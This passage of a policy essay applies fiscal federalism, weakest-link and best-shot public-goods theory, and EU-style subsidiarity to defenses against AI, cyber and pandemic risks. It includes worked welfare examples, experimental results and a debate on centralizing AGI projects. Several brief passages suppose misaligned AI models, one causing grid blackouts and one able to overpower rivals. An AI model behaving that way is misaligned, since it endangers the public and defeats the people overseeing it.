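The cutoff depends on how much the regions differ. If they valued protection at 1 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, local choice would remain better until k reached about 0.26. If both valued it at 3, a uniform level would suit both, and even the smallest spillover would make central provision better. Whether a defensive function belongs at a higher level therefore depends both on how much of its benefit crosses a border and on how much the places on either side differ in what they need.

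### Sharing a laboratory

Economies of scale violate Oates's other condition. Suppose both regions need a laboratory to test AI models, a laboratory costs 1 however many regions use it, and k is 0.1. Local choice yields 9.54 before subtracting the cost of testing.

| Arrangement at k = 0.1 | Welfare before laboratory costs | Laboratories | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each region chooses its defense and builds its own laboratory | 9.54 | 2 | 7.54 |
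| A center sets one level and runs one laboratory | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Each region chooses its defense and both use one laboratory | 9.54 | 1 | 8.54 |

In the first two rows, the center's advantage comes entirely from building one laboratory instead of two. The regions can save the same amount by sharing a laboratory, so those two rows alone don't justify handing their defense to the center. In the terms used for police services, economies of scale in production are not a reason to centralize provision.

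This result assumes that the laboratory charges only enough to cover its costs and can't tell its users what to do. If it were the only supplier, it could charge each region almost 1, the price of building a laboratory of its own, and leave the two regions with barely more than 7.54 between them. If it could refuse service to any region that did not adopt its preferred level of defense, it could impose the center's uniform policy, and total welfare would fall to 8. Any nested system is in danger if a shared producer gains this kind of control.

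The example also assumes that sharing is free, but the regions would have to agree on what to test, whose models to test first and how to split the bill. If the negotiations and resulting delays cost more than 0.54, the uniform center would be the better choice. Two neighboring regions would probably reach an agreement for less than that, but fifty governments that distrust one another might not.

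### Grants and minimum standards

A higher authority can correct for a spillover without taking over the service. The usual remedy in fiscal federalism is a matching grant, in which the higher authority pays part of the cost of each unit that a local government buys. Its share should increase with the size of the spillover.

In the example, each unit of defense in the farming region is worth 4k to the port region. At k = 0.1, a grant of 0.4 per unit, matching that benefit, would lead the farming region to raise its defense from 1.8 to 2.2. A grant of 0.2 per unit would lead the port region to raise its defense from 3.6 to 3.8. Total welfare would rise from 9.54 to 9.64, the maximum for a spillover of this size. The grants would not be worthwhile if running the program cost more than this gain of 0.1. At k = 0.4, the same method would raise welfare from 7.44 to 9.04.

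The center needs to know the size of the spillover to set these grants, but it gets much of its information from the governments that want the money. A region has reason to exaggerate how much its defense helps others, because a larger reported spillover earns it a larger grant. Von Hagen warns that grants based on false reports can make matters worse, and cites research by Robert Inman that found at best a very weak link between American federal grants and actual spillovers. Spillovers from computer security may be even harder to verify than those from a road or a park, since a utility that prevents an attack may never know which other utilities the attacker would have reached next.

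The center needs less detailed information to set a minimum standard, which local governments may exceed at their own expense. At k = 0.2, for example, a uniform central level gives total welfare of 9, slightly more than the 8.96 under local choice. If the center instead requires at least 2.4 units of defense everywhere, the farming region must raise its level from 1.6 to 2.4, while the port region still buys the 3.2 units it wants. Total welfare is then 9.28.

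*Tobin Meets Oates* supports this arrangement on different grounds. The paper considers people who care whether everyone in the country has a decent level of a particular service. Many people presumably feel this way about safe drinking water. For a relevant range of such preferences, a national minimum with local additions was more efficient than the other systems analyzed.

However, the total does not show who pays. With a floor of 2.4, the port region gains 0.64, but the farming region loses 0.32 because it has to buy defense that partly protects the port. Under fiscal equivalence, the port region should pay for its share of that benefit. If it gave the farming region 0.4, both would be better off than under local choice. Similarly, if a national rule requires small utilities to protect everyone else but provides no funding, the utilities have to pay for that protection themselves.

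### Whether a center could treat each place differently

So far, the center in the example has had to supply both regions equally. A center that knew everything about the regions and wanted only to maximize total welfare could do better. It would count what each unit of defense is worth in both regions and choose 2 + 2k units for the farming region and 4 − 2k for the port region. Total welfare would be 10 − 4k + 4k², which is 10k² more than under local choice. Such a center could therefore match local choice when there is no spillover and do better whenever there is one.

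Central governments do sometimes vary what they supply from place to place. Von Hagen points out that before 1989 the West German government defended the east of the country more heavily than the west because it was closer to the Soviet threat. A national cyber agency could likewise send more help to ports than to farms. The assumption of uniform provision is therefore weaker than it looks in Oates's theorem, and if the case for local choice rested only on that assumption, better information could eventually remove much of the case.

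Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, strengthened the argument by dropping the assumptions that the center provides the same amount to every district and that it is benevolent. In their model, each district elects a representative to a central legislature, which can give the districts different amounts while taxpayers everywhere share the cost. Sharing the cost creates a conflict, because each district wants more for itself at the others' expense.

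The outcome depends on how the legislators behave. If they put their own districts first, a bare majority can take the benefits while the minority still pays its share of the cost. Besley and Coate model this by having one representative, picked at random, decide for everyone, so nobody knows in advance which district will be favored. Agrawal and colleagues explain that if there are no spillovers, this representative gives the other district nothing, because defending it would not benefit the representative's own voters.

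Even if legislators cooperate to try to maximize their joint gains, voters can undermine them. Each district pays only part of the cost of what it receives, so its voters have reason to elect someone who wants more spending than they do. When every district does this, the legislature spends too much even though it does what its members want.

The two-region example shows how damaging this can be. Suppose that the regions split all costs equally and that there is no spillover. A representative of the farming region with full control would buy 4 units for the farms, twice what the region would buy with its own money, and none for the port. A representative of the port region would buy 8 units for the port and none for the farms. If legislators cooperated, voters would do best to elect people who value defense twice as much as they do, and the farms would get 4 units and the port 8. In all three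 cases, the excess spending cancels the whole gain, and total welfare is zero. Welfare falls that far partly because costs rise steeply in the example, so only the direction of the result applies to real legislatures.

The next table compares all four arrangements, leaving out laboratories. In the last column, one region's representative decides for both and the regions split the costs. Total welfare happens to be the same whichever region is in control.

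| Spillover k | Local choice | Uniform center | Perfectly tailored center | Center run by one region's representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.54 | 9 | 9.64 | 2.88 |
| 0.2 | 8.96 | 9 | 9.36 | 5.12 |
| 0.3 | 8.26 | 9 | 9.16 | 6.72 |
| 0.4 | 7.44 | 9 | 9.04 | 7.68 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

With this more political center, local choice is better until k reaches about 0.38, twice the earlier cutoff. The case for local choice also no longer depends on the regions being different. If both regions valued protection at 3, local choice would still be better until k reached a third, whereas under Oates's assumptions identical districts would lose nothing under a uniform center. In Besley and Coate's own model, too, local choice is better at low spillovers even between identical districts.

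A rule that entitled every region to equal treatment could usefully restrain the majority. Under such a rule, a representative of the farming region would buy 2 units for each region, and a representative of the port region would buy 4. Either choice yields 8 at any level of spillover, whereas without the rule the political center does that well only at k = 0.5. Besley and Coate doubt that the rule is workable for spending, because equal treatment is so hard to define. It would make little sense to spend equally on flood defenses for a coastal district and an inland one, or on security for a port and a wheat farm.

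A central authority's behavior depends partly on who can hold it to account. Von Hagen concludes that the case for local control is stronger where citizens have less influence over the central government and where local preferences differ more. Both conditions would apply to a global authority for AI defense, which would serve very different countries and probably answer to their governments rather than to voters.

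Large spillovers reduce the conflict. At k = 0.5, a representative in full control would supply both regions equally, because defending the other region protects the representative's own voters just as well. The regions would still disagree about the amount, since the farming region would choose 2 units for each and the port region 4. Even with the wrong amount, though, total welfare would be 8, compared with 6.5 under local choice. Political bargaining therefore does the most damage when a center takes over tasks whose benefits stay local, such as patching one town's pumps, and the least when the tasks protect everyone.

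## Weakest-link and best-shot defenses

The two-region example assumed that a strong effort in one place can make up for a weak effort in another. Economists had traditionally assumed the same about public goods, adding up what each member supplied. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that contributions often combine in other ways, and that this changes how much harm free-riding does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the main cases with a city's defenses. If a wall's strength depends on the total work its builders put in, their efforts add up. If the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest may count.

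Threshold goods are a fourth case. A warning satellite that costs 100 million dollars protects nobody if its backers raise only 90 million. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the members' contributions and T is the threshold.

| Type of good | Protection for everyone | Who free-rides | What goes wrong | Help from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Members who gain least for what effort costs them | Too little effort in total | Matching grants |
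| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Nobody, since slacking lowers one's own protection | One poor or indifferent member holds everyone down | A common minimum and aid to weak members |
| Best shot | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Everyone except the provider | The provider stops too early | Shared funding for the most capable teams |
| Threshold | Full if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise none | Members who expect the rest to reach T without them | The total falls short | A clear target and an exchange of pledges |

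Many defenses fall between these types. In a 1985 correction to the article, Hirshleifer described a range of cases between the sum and the weakest link, in which every contribution counts but the smallest ones count most.

### Who should pay whom

Suppose the farming and port regions share a computer network, so each is only as safe as the less protected of the two. The farming region still values a unit of protection at 2 and the port region at 4, and g units still cost each region g²/2. The farming region buys 2 units. The port region would like 4 but also stops at 2, because any more would be wasted. Total welfare is 8, but it would be 9 at the best common level of 3 units each. A weakest-link good requires uniform provision, which was the center's disadvantage in Oates's theorem.

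Going from 2 units to 3 costs the farming region a net 0.5 and brings the port region 1.5. If the port region pays the farming region 1, both are better off. The payment must be conditional on buying the third unit, since the farming region would keep an unconditional gift and still buy only 2. The port region could send its own technicians instead of money.

With a best-shot good, the money should flow the other way. Suppose each region can build a tool for detecting attacks, and both can use the better one. Left to themselves, the port region builds a tool of quality 4 and the farming region builds nothing. Quality 6 would be best for the two together, but the port region would lose by raising the quality that far unless the farming region helped to pay.

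Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls short by much less for weakest-link goods than for sums, and by more for best-shot goods. In Varian's simpler model, where each member's cost per unit of effort is constant, best-shot goods do exactly as badly as sums, and in both, one member does all the work while the rest free-ride. That member may be the wrong one, because whoever cares most about the system is not always the one who can protect it most cheaply.

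With weakest-link goods, a member gains nothing by acting alone, so a group can get stuck at a low level of effort that none of its members wants. Differences among members make this worse. Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very burdensome.

The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett have written at length about how such goods work between countries. Disease eradication is the standard weakest-link example. As long as smallpox circulated in one country, all the others had to keep vaccinating, so rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid is the standard best-shot example, since one country that succeeds saves all the rest. A single campaign can involve both types, as when one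 good vaccine is enough for the world but every country has to use it.

### A hundred defenders and five research teams

Suppose an engineered pathogen released in any of 100 jurisdictions will reach all of them, and each jurisdiction has a 0.99 chance of preventing a release. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a release is more likely than not even though each jurisdiction is very reliable. To raise the group's chance of success to 0.9, each jurisdiction would have to cut its risk of failure from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

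Defenders can also try to change how failures combine. If the same 100 jurisdictions could contain a single release, so that disaster required at least two, their chance of avoiding disaster would be about 0.74, even if none of them got better at preventing releases.

Having more defenders helps when one success is enough. If five teams each have a 0.3 chance of finding a solution that everyone can use, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.83. Each additional team adds less than the one before: the second raises the chance by 21 percentage points and the fifth by only 7. At some point, the money would do more good if it were spent on a better laboratory for the existing teams. Both calculations assume that the defenders succeed or fail independently, which is wrong if they share a flaw.

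### An experiment with weak links

In *All it takes is one*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange compared weakest-link and additive contributions in a Vienna laboratory experiment with 580 students in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Contributions paid a return to the whole group, and every member lost 15 euros if the group missed a threshold. The threshold applied to each member's contribution in the weakest-link groups and to the total in the additive groups.

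Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens per person, or 150 in total. Others knew only that it lay within a narrow range (14 to 16 tokens per person) or a wide one (10 to 20). Before the main round, the students saw each other's nonbinding pledges. The table gives the average chance that a group reached its threshold.

| What the group knew | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold | 90% | 60% |
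| A narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| A wide range | 15% | 50% |

Weakest-link groups were the most successful when they knew the threshold, because everyone could see what to give and why it mattered, but they did badly when the threshold was uncertain. In the additive groups, the differences between conditions were too small to distinguish from chance, with only about ten groups in each.

Average contributions barely changed with uncertainty, but a few people gave too little and caused their groups to fail. In the weakest-link groups facing the wide range, 5 percent of students gave nothing. At that rate, a random group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and 40 percent of these groups were certain to fail because somebody had given less than 10. In an additive group, generous members could have made up the difference.

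Pledges helped a great deal. In an earlier round without them, only 30 percent of groups with a known threshold reached it under either rule, and weakest-link groups facing the wide range had a 2 percent chance of reaching theirs.

Other experiments have found that uncertainty also harms additive goods. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) reports games in which groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold. They contributed more erratically when they didn't, and did especially badly when they didn't know the odds either. In a similar experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty cut the success rate from 80 percent to 7 percent. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that trust explains the difference. Their students largely kept their pledges, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave only about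 half of what they had promised.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this research to AI, where developers disagree about how much risk is unacceptable and can't see how others would respond to a warning. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses under such uncertainty. The Vienna results suggest that this claim is too strong for tasks where efforts add up and people keep their word, but they support it for tasks where one weak member is enough to cause failure. Real defenders have options the students lacked, such as inspecting a weak member or paying for its improvements.

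### AI safety contains several kinds of good

Blomquist and colleagues find all three of Hirshleifer's types within AI safety. Writing common standards for safety tests takes the combined efforts of many countries, much as phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals did. Basic safety and monitoring are weakest-link goods, because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. Research breakthroughs, such as a better method of formal verification, are best-shot goods. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should.

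A best-shot good helps everyone only if its discoverer shares it, and Blomquist and colleagues call one obstacle to sharing the "safety-capability paradox." Research on how a model works internally may improve oversight but also show rivals how to build a more powerful model. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing such findings through trusted intermediaries or leaving out the sensitive details. Other work, such as test procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, is easier to share.

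They also warn that calling safety a global responsibility could let the leading developers and their governments avoid accountability. They see promise in starting locally, since nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or regional rules that later shaped international ones. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for instance, led to reforms in the United States before it influenced standards abroad. This model works well for risks that cause small accidents first, but poorly for a weakest-link failure that reaches every country the first time it happens.

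Poorer countries may see safety rules as an obstacle to their development, as many saw limits on emissions. The United Nations climate convention addressed this concern with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities," under which all countries share the task but carry different burdens. For a weakest-link good, this has to mean that richer countries pay more of the cost, not that poorer countries do less, because the poorer countries' level of safety would become everyone's.

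### One careless developer or one careful one

Protection from misaligned AI is the hardest case to classify. It is a weakest-link good if one careless developer can endanger everybody, and a best-shot good if one careful developer can save everybody. Each additional developer adds risk in the first case and another chance of success in the second.

Forethought's article on a single Western AGI project offers a very uncertain best guess that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Aaron Scher replied that the article had left out an important argument. Scher compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. Scher thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so one bad draw could be catastrophic, while getting a good draw three months earlier might not help much. Scher therefore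 argues that the world should draw as rarely as possible and improve the contents of the urn between draws.

One of the article's authors answered that a single responsible company might also reduce the risk for everyone by finding a reliable method of alignment and sharing it, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power, or showing that safe practices can be profitable. Scher put the chances that these achievements would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe at 75, 30 and 20 percent respectively, but doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors. If the evidence led a government to halt the other developers, Scher would count that as centralization too. The article uses the word only for a single project that trains all the leading models, so part of the disagreement is about terms.

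Both effects can operate at once. Scher mentions a 5 percent risk of misalignment per project as an illustration. Suppose each project also has a 30 percent chance of finding a shareable solution, as in the earlier example. With one project, there is then a 30 percent chance of a solution and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. With five, the chance of at least one solution rises to 83 percent and the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 23 percent. Which is better depends on whether a solution would arrive in time and whether the other projects would adopt it.

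Theft raises a similar problem. In an example with numbers that Scher admits are made up, a thief might have a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from a single project. With three projects, the thief would have to divide the effort, so the risk to each might fall to 33 percent, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to about 70 percent. Forethought replies that a single project could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and that a government could require strong security at several companies.

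The author who defended the good apple thought that for the next few years, one careful developer could do more good than one careless developer could do harm, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. Scher disagreed, even about the near term. The author's view seems more plausible than Scher's as long as a failed system does limited damage and leaves others time to learn from it. After that, alignment resembles the smallpox vaccine in that one team can discover the method, but everyone able to build a dangerous system has to use it, unless the careful developer's AI can stop the careless developer's.

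### A common minimum without one authority

A weakest-link good requires every member to meet a minimum level of defense. This doesn't require a single defender, although such goods are often used to argue for one. In the network example, the two regions can reach the best level by agreeing on 3 units each and a payment of 1, and each keeps control of its own defenses. The smallpox campaign worked in much the same way. The World Health Organization coordinated it and outside donors helped to pay, while national health services did most of the vaccinating.

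Courts can also enforce a minimum level of protection. Varian shows that making one party pay for every failure doesn't work for weakest-link goods, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to protect itself, and the system then fails there. A standard of due care avoids this problem because members who meet it owe nothing when the system fails, and those who fall below it pay for the harm to the others. If the court sets the standard at the efficient level, each member does best by meeting it as long as the others do. The standard also gives everyone a clear target, which helped the Vienna groups.

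Where nobody knows the right level, members can at least learn each other's plans. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. Its staff would look for gaps and conflicts, and members who failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. A public body would run the registry, but members would still make and carry out their own plans.

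A weak member that knows the others depend on it can hold out for a larger payment. In the network example, the farming region could demand almost 1.5 before the port region would do better to refuse. A country that rejects both the standard and the money is a more serious problem, because someone then has to pressure it. Several governments could together cut off its supply of advanced chips, but one government that kept selling could defeat the embargo, so the embargo is also a weakest-link good.

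## Subsidiarity as a rule about the burden of proof

In the two-region example, the better arrangement depended on whether the spillover passed a cutoff. Governments deciding whether to move a defensive function to a higher authority rarely have good enough numbers to tell whether theirs does. When the evidence is poor, subsidiarity leaves the function with the more local unit. The philosopher Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, describes it as a presumption in favor of that unit, which others can rebut by showing that a higher authority would achieve certain objectives better. Oates's decentralization theorem derives a preference for local choice from differences in what people need, whereas subsidiarity starts from that preference.

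People who accept the presumption still disagree about how strong the reasons for overriding it must be. *Subsidiarity in Global Governance* (Jachtenfuchs and Krisch, 2016) distinguishes a weak version, under which any advantage of acting at a higher level is enough, from a strong version, under which only serious reasons in exceptional cases are enough. Suppose the best estimate of the spillover between the two regions is 0.25. Total welfare would then be 9 under the uniform center and about 8.6 under local choice. That small advantage justifies a transfer under the weak version. A supporter of the strong version would reject the transfer, because the estimate may be wrong, the center may abuse its power, and people have an interest in governing themselves even when someone else could do it slightly better.

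### Leaving smaller units alone and helping them

Pius XI (1931) gave the principle its best-known form in *Quadragesimo Anno*. He thought that individualism had nearly destroyed the guilds and other associations that once stood between people and the state, and that the state was overwhelmed by the work those groups used to do. He wrote that it was a grave wrong to give a larger body what smaller ones could do for themselves. He added that every social body has a duty to help its members and "never destroy and absorb them."

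The duty not to interfere and the duty to help each guard against misuse of the other. A national cyber agency with only the first duty could watch a small water utility fail and call that respect for local control. With only the second, it could take over the utility's pumps and call that assistance. Under both, the agency should warn the utility about a software flaw, supply the corrected software and perhaps pay for a technician, while the utility still decides when to stop its pumps.

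Pius XI had seen state help turn into control. In a passage that plainly refers to Fascist Italy, he described a government that had organized workers and employers into official syndicates, given the syndicates a monopoly on labor agreements and banned strikes. He acknowledged that the system had some advantages, but reported that some people feared the state was replacing free activity instead of giving it the help it needed.

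The two duties are older than the encyclical. Follesdal finds them in Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, who held that responsibility for people unable to care for themselves fell first to the family, then to the community, and finally to the ruler. The ruler had to keep granaries as a last resort, and could not tax people so heavily that they could not perform their own duties. An unfunded security rule that used up a small utility's repair budget would violate the same condition.

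### Catholic, federal and European versions

The Catholic version covers all of society, including families, unions and professional bodies as well as governments. It is not an argument for a minimal state. Pius XI acknowledged that large associations now had to do many things that small ones once did, and he thought that a state free of lesser business would be better at the work only it could do, which he listed as "directing, watching, urging, restraining." He also accepted that the state might reserve certain kinds of property that carried too much power to leave in private hands. An AI system capable of overpowering its rivals would be an obvious candidate for state ownership, but that would leave the problem of who restrains the state.

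Pope Leo XIV has since brought AI into the same tradition with an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labor and capital, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Pius XI had issued *Quadragesimo Anno* on the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The choice of date places AI alongside the industrial economy as a problem for Catholic social teaching.

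In the federal version, power begins with the smaller units. Political Theology's *Subsidiarity from Below* traces this idea to a 1571 synod of Reformed churches at Emden, which held that no church could dominate another. The synod would take up only matters that congregations and their regional assemblies could not resolve. Johannes Althusius, a Calvinist jurist who later lived in Emden, set out a similar political theory in 1603. American Reformer's *From Consociatio to Subsidiarity* explains that he pictured society as a series of associations, from families and guilds to towns and provinces, with power arising from their consent. Follesdal describes a comparable arrangement in Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, before the fourteenth century. The chief could not take over the tribes' responsibilities, and a dissatisfied tribal head could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction.

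Althusius's view and the Catholic view differ on what a higher authority has to prove. For Althusius, a world body for AI defense would need to show that its members had granted it a power, however useful that power might be. In the Catholic view, a duty to help does not depend on a treaty, so a rich country might owe a poor one assistance that neither had agreed to.

The European Union (EU) turned the principle into law. Granat notes in *Subsidiarity as a Principle of EU Governance* that the EU's version applies only to public authorities and may have developed independently of the Catholic one, partly through German federalism. The principle first entered the treaties in 1987, for environmental policy alone, and became a general rule with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The British supported it as a brake on political integration, while the German states (*Länder*) supported it because they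 feared losing powers to both their own federal government and the EU.

### The European Union's test

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union applies the subsidiarity test only where the Union and its member states share a power. For a proposed measure to pass, all three of these statements must be true:

1. The member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally.
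2. Because of the scale or effects of the action, the Union can achieve the objective better.
3. The Union does no more than the objective requires. Lawyers call this proportionality and treat it as a separate principle.

A shared European laboratory for testing frontier models would probably meet the first two conditions, because many member states could not afford their own and a single laboratory could serve all of them. Under the third, the laboratory could examine models and report the results, but could not take over the national agencies that use the results. Under the second condition, if neither the member states nor the Union could make a foreign developer cooperate, the member states' failure would not be a reason to hand the task to the Union.

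Granat points out that the Union has no duty to act whenever a measure would pass, but that once it does act, member states can no longer regulate the matter on their own. The treaty also does not specify when a power should return to them. This is a serious omission for emergencies. A center might have good reason to control access to a dangerous model for six months but not for ten years, yet it bears the burden of proof only at the start.

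The test does not apply to some powers. Under Article 4(2), national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Union cannot acquire it by showing that it would handle it better. Much of AI defense, such as tracking foreign hackers or protecting military networks, may count as national security. Governments have reason to define the term broadly, because calling a system a matter of national security could keep the Union's inspectors away from it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2020, when it held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

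### How national parliaments can object

Under the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, national parliaments review proposed EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends them each draft, and a parliament that thinks a draft violates subsidiarity has eight weeks to explain why. Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two.

If the objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, parliaments have shown a "yellow card" and the Commission must review its draft. It may still keep the proposal unchanged if it gives reasons. If the objections reach a majority on an ordinary law, the result is an "orange card." If the Commission still keeps the proposal, a majority of votes in the European Parliament or 55 percent of the member governments can stop it on grounds of subsidiarity. In the first fifteen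 years of the system, parliaments showed three yellow cards and no orange ones.

| Year | Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Balancing the right to strike with companies' freedom to operate across borders | 19 of 54 | 18 | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget | 18 of 56 | 14 | The Commission kept it, and 20 countries created the office in 2017 |
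| 2016 | Pay for workers whose employers send them temporarily to another member state | 22 of 56 | 19 | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

Even the one withdrawal was not a clear victory for subsidiarity. The Commission maintained that the strike proposal did not violate the principle and dropped it because it lacked political support. The countries that wanted the prosecutor's office went ahead without the others, which respected the objectors' choice better than a law binding every country would have. The third card drew the most votes but changed little.

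When the procedure was still fairly new, Jachtenfuchs and Krisch judged it moderately successful and more useful than review by the Court of Justice. They cited the legal scholar Paul Craig, who found only slightly more than ten real subsidiarity challenges before the Court in nearly twenty years. They also doubted that parliaments would object often, because in most European countries the parliamentary majority supports the government, which may already have backed the proposal in Brussels.

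### A rule for every electricity network

Suppose a world body proposed that every electricity network must be able to run without AI. The worry would be sensible, because operators have to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If many of them used the same few AI models for this, a faulty update or a misaligned model could black out cities in dozens of countries at once. Whether the rule would pass a subsidiarity test like the EU's depends heavily on how its drafters state the aim.

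They might define the aim as uniform protection of all networks against AI failure. No country can achieve that alone because it has no authority over other countries' networks, so the first condition holds. A body with authority over every network could, so the second holds too. The third holds because uniformity requires a rule for every network. The proposal therefore meets all three conditions, even though nobody has shown that it would make any household safer.

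Most countries can work on their own toward a local electricity supply that stays reliable even when AI fails. A small island might keep diesel generators and a crew who can work the switches by hand. A large network might keep ordinary control software on separate computers and plan which factories to disconnect so that hospitals stay on. Running by hand may be cheap for the island but nearly impossible for a network that balances millions of rooftop solar panels. Under the second half of subsidiarity, a country that can't afford any backup has a claim to money, equipment or engineers, but its need for help doesn't justify giving orders to countries that can afford their own.

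Countries have a legitimate interest in neighbors' networks that connect to their own. In November 2006, a German operator switched off a power line over a river to let a cruise ship pass. This overloaded other lines, and the failure spread until some 15 million households in several countries lost power. No single country can stop failures from crossing borders, but this supports common rules only for countries that share a network. Iceland's grid is not connected to any other country's, so Iceland would not need to be included.

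The best argument for a global rule is that if a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, every country running it might have to switch it off. A government that depended on the model to run its power grid would have a strong reason to refuse, and its refusal could endanger everyone. Being able to do without the model therefore contributes to a weakest-link good, and the proposal meets the first two conditions. It probably still fails the third, because a rule against depending on any one model would be enough. A grid that could switch to an unrelated model or to ordinary software could obey the shutdown order just as well. The original wording would be necessary only if defenders might have to switch off all advanced AI at once, and its supporters would have to argue for that.

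Germany had a similar problem with wording. According to Granat, the 1949 constitution let the federal government legislate on certain shared matters when uniform living conditions across the *Länder* called for it. Courts could not enforce this limit, because the government could draft any law to satisfy it. A 1994 amendment replaced uniform conditions with equivalent ones and required federal regulation to be necessary in the national interest. The new wording gave the principle some force, and the Constitutional Court found several federal laws incompatible with the clause, including one on junior professors. Lawmakers responded in 2006 with another amendment that narrowed the test to a limited list of subjects.

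### Who sets the aim and who judges

The electricity case supports a common objection to subsidiarity, that whoever defines the objectives has already decided the result. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch make this criticism of the EU's test, which presupposes agreement about objectives. If central institutions make the final decision on objectives, they may choose ones that enlarge their own powers. Follesdal largely concedes the point. He argues that subsidiarity gives specific answers only when the ultimate objectives are already settled, and that it can't resolve a conflict between bodies that pursue different ones.

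Jachtenfuchs and Krisch recommend applying subsidiarity mainly where governments have agreed in advance which aims are permissible. An AI treaty could follow this advice by listing a few narrow aims, such as preventing a failure from crossing borders, and requiring the drafters of each new rule to rely on one of them. That would rule out uniformity for its own sake, but it would not settle a serious argument for equal standards, that people in poor countries deserve protection as good as anyone else's. Traditions of subsidiarity differ on such claims of justice. As Jachtenfuchs and Krisch explain, models of fiscal federalism accept central measures only if they correct a harmful spillover and leave no unit worse off, while Catholic social thought also allows measures that leave some units worse off for the sake of justice.

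Even when the aim is clear, someone has to judge whether smaller units can meet it, and every possible judge has an interest in the answer. A central court may favor the center it belongs to. A country that earns tax revenue from a careless developer will probably find its own safety rules sufficient. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch expect subsidiarity to protect smaller units better when those units help interpret it. They doubt that anyone will build a global version of the yellow card, but note that national courts and parliaments can put pressure on an international body by withholding compliance. That is a useful check on most rules, but it is dangerous when applied to a shutdown order, because a single refusal could defeat the order. A power to demand reasons, like the yellow card, carries less risk than a veto. But the yellow card's eight weeks are too long to wait while attackers are using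 a flaw, so objections to urgent measures would have to come afterward.

Jachtenfuchs and Krisch predict that powerful states will resist subsidiarity in any regime that benefits them by constraining other countries, and governments that host frontier AI developers could be in that position. They also think the principle works better on formal decisions than on informal influence. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, which turned to "best practices" and cooperative programs that put pressure on states without giving them a decision to contest. A technical standard for AI that every insurer requires could have much the same effect.

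Even the word "local" can be hard to apply. Da Silva, a legal scholar, observes that the unit closest to a problem and the unit most affected by it may differ, though he thinks rough understandings of both terms guide real decisions. For example, a data center in a small town might run a model that people use in fifty countries. The town's council is closest to the machines, but almost everyone the model could harm lives somewhere else.

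### Injustice inside small units

Critics also say that subsidiarity protects unjust institutions, and Follesdal lists alleged examples ranging from the patriarchal family to colonial empire. A government that used AI to watch and punish its own citizens could invoke the principle to keep foreign inspectors out.

Follesdal responds by distinguishing two kinds of theories. Immunity-protecting theories shield a unit from outside interference and contain no check on how it treats people inside or outside its borders. Under person-promoting theories, a unit deserves authority only to the extent that its authority serves individuals' interests. He finds person-promoting theories easier to justify but admits that they give weaker support to subsidiarity. Under these theories, the government that spies on its citizens would have no claim to be left alone. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch reach a similar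 position on human rights. They think national and international bodies should define these rights together because national politics may be biased against vulnerable groups.

This is a good answer to the critics, but letting a center judge how a smaller unit treats its people gives it a standing reason to intervene. A center with far better AI than anyone else could use that reason as a pretext. That risk is smaller if one body investigates abuses and a different one controls the means of stopping them.

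A presumption for local control is most dangerous when defenders must act before they have proof. If a pandemic is the first clear evidence that countries cannot contain engineered pathogens separately, a strong burden of proof will have protected their independence but delayed joint action until after the disaster. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch allow for this by varying the burden, favoring strong subsidiarity as the general rule and the weak version for international security and other matters where one country's actions directly harm another. The lower burden should cover only policies aimed at the cross-border harm itself, not related matters. Under this approach, a world body would need only fairly modest evidence of danger to require tests of models that might help design a pathogen, but it would need much better reasons to tell a town how to run its pumps.

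## Defensive functions with a case for global scale

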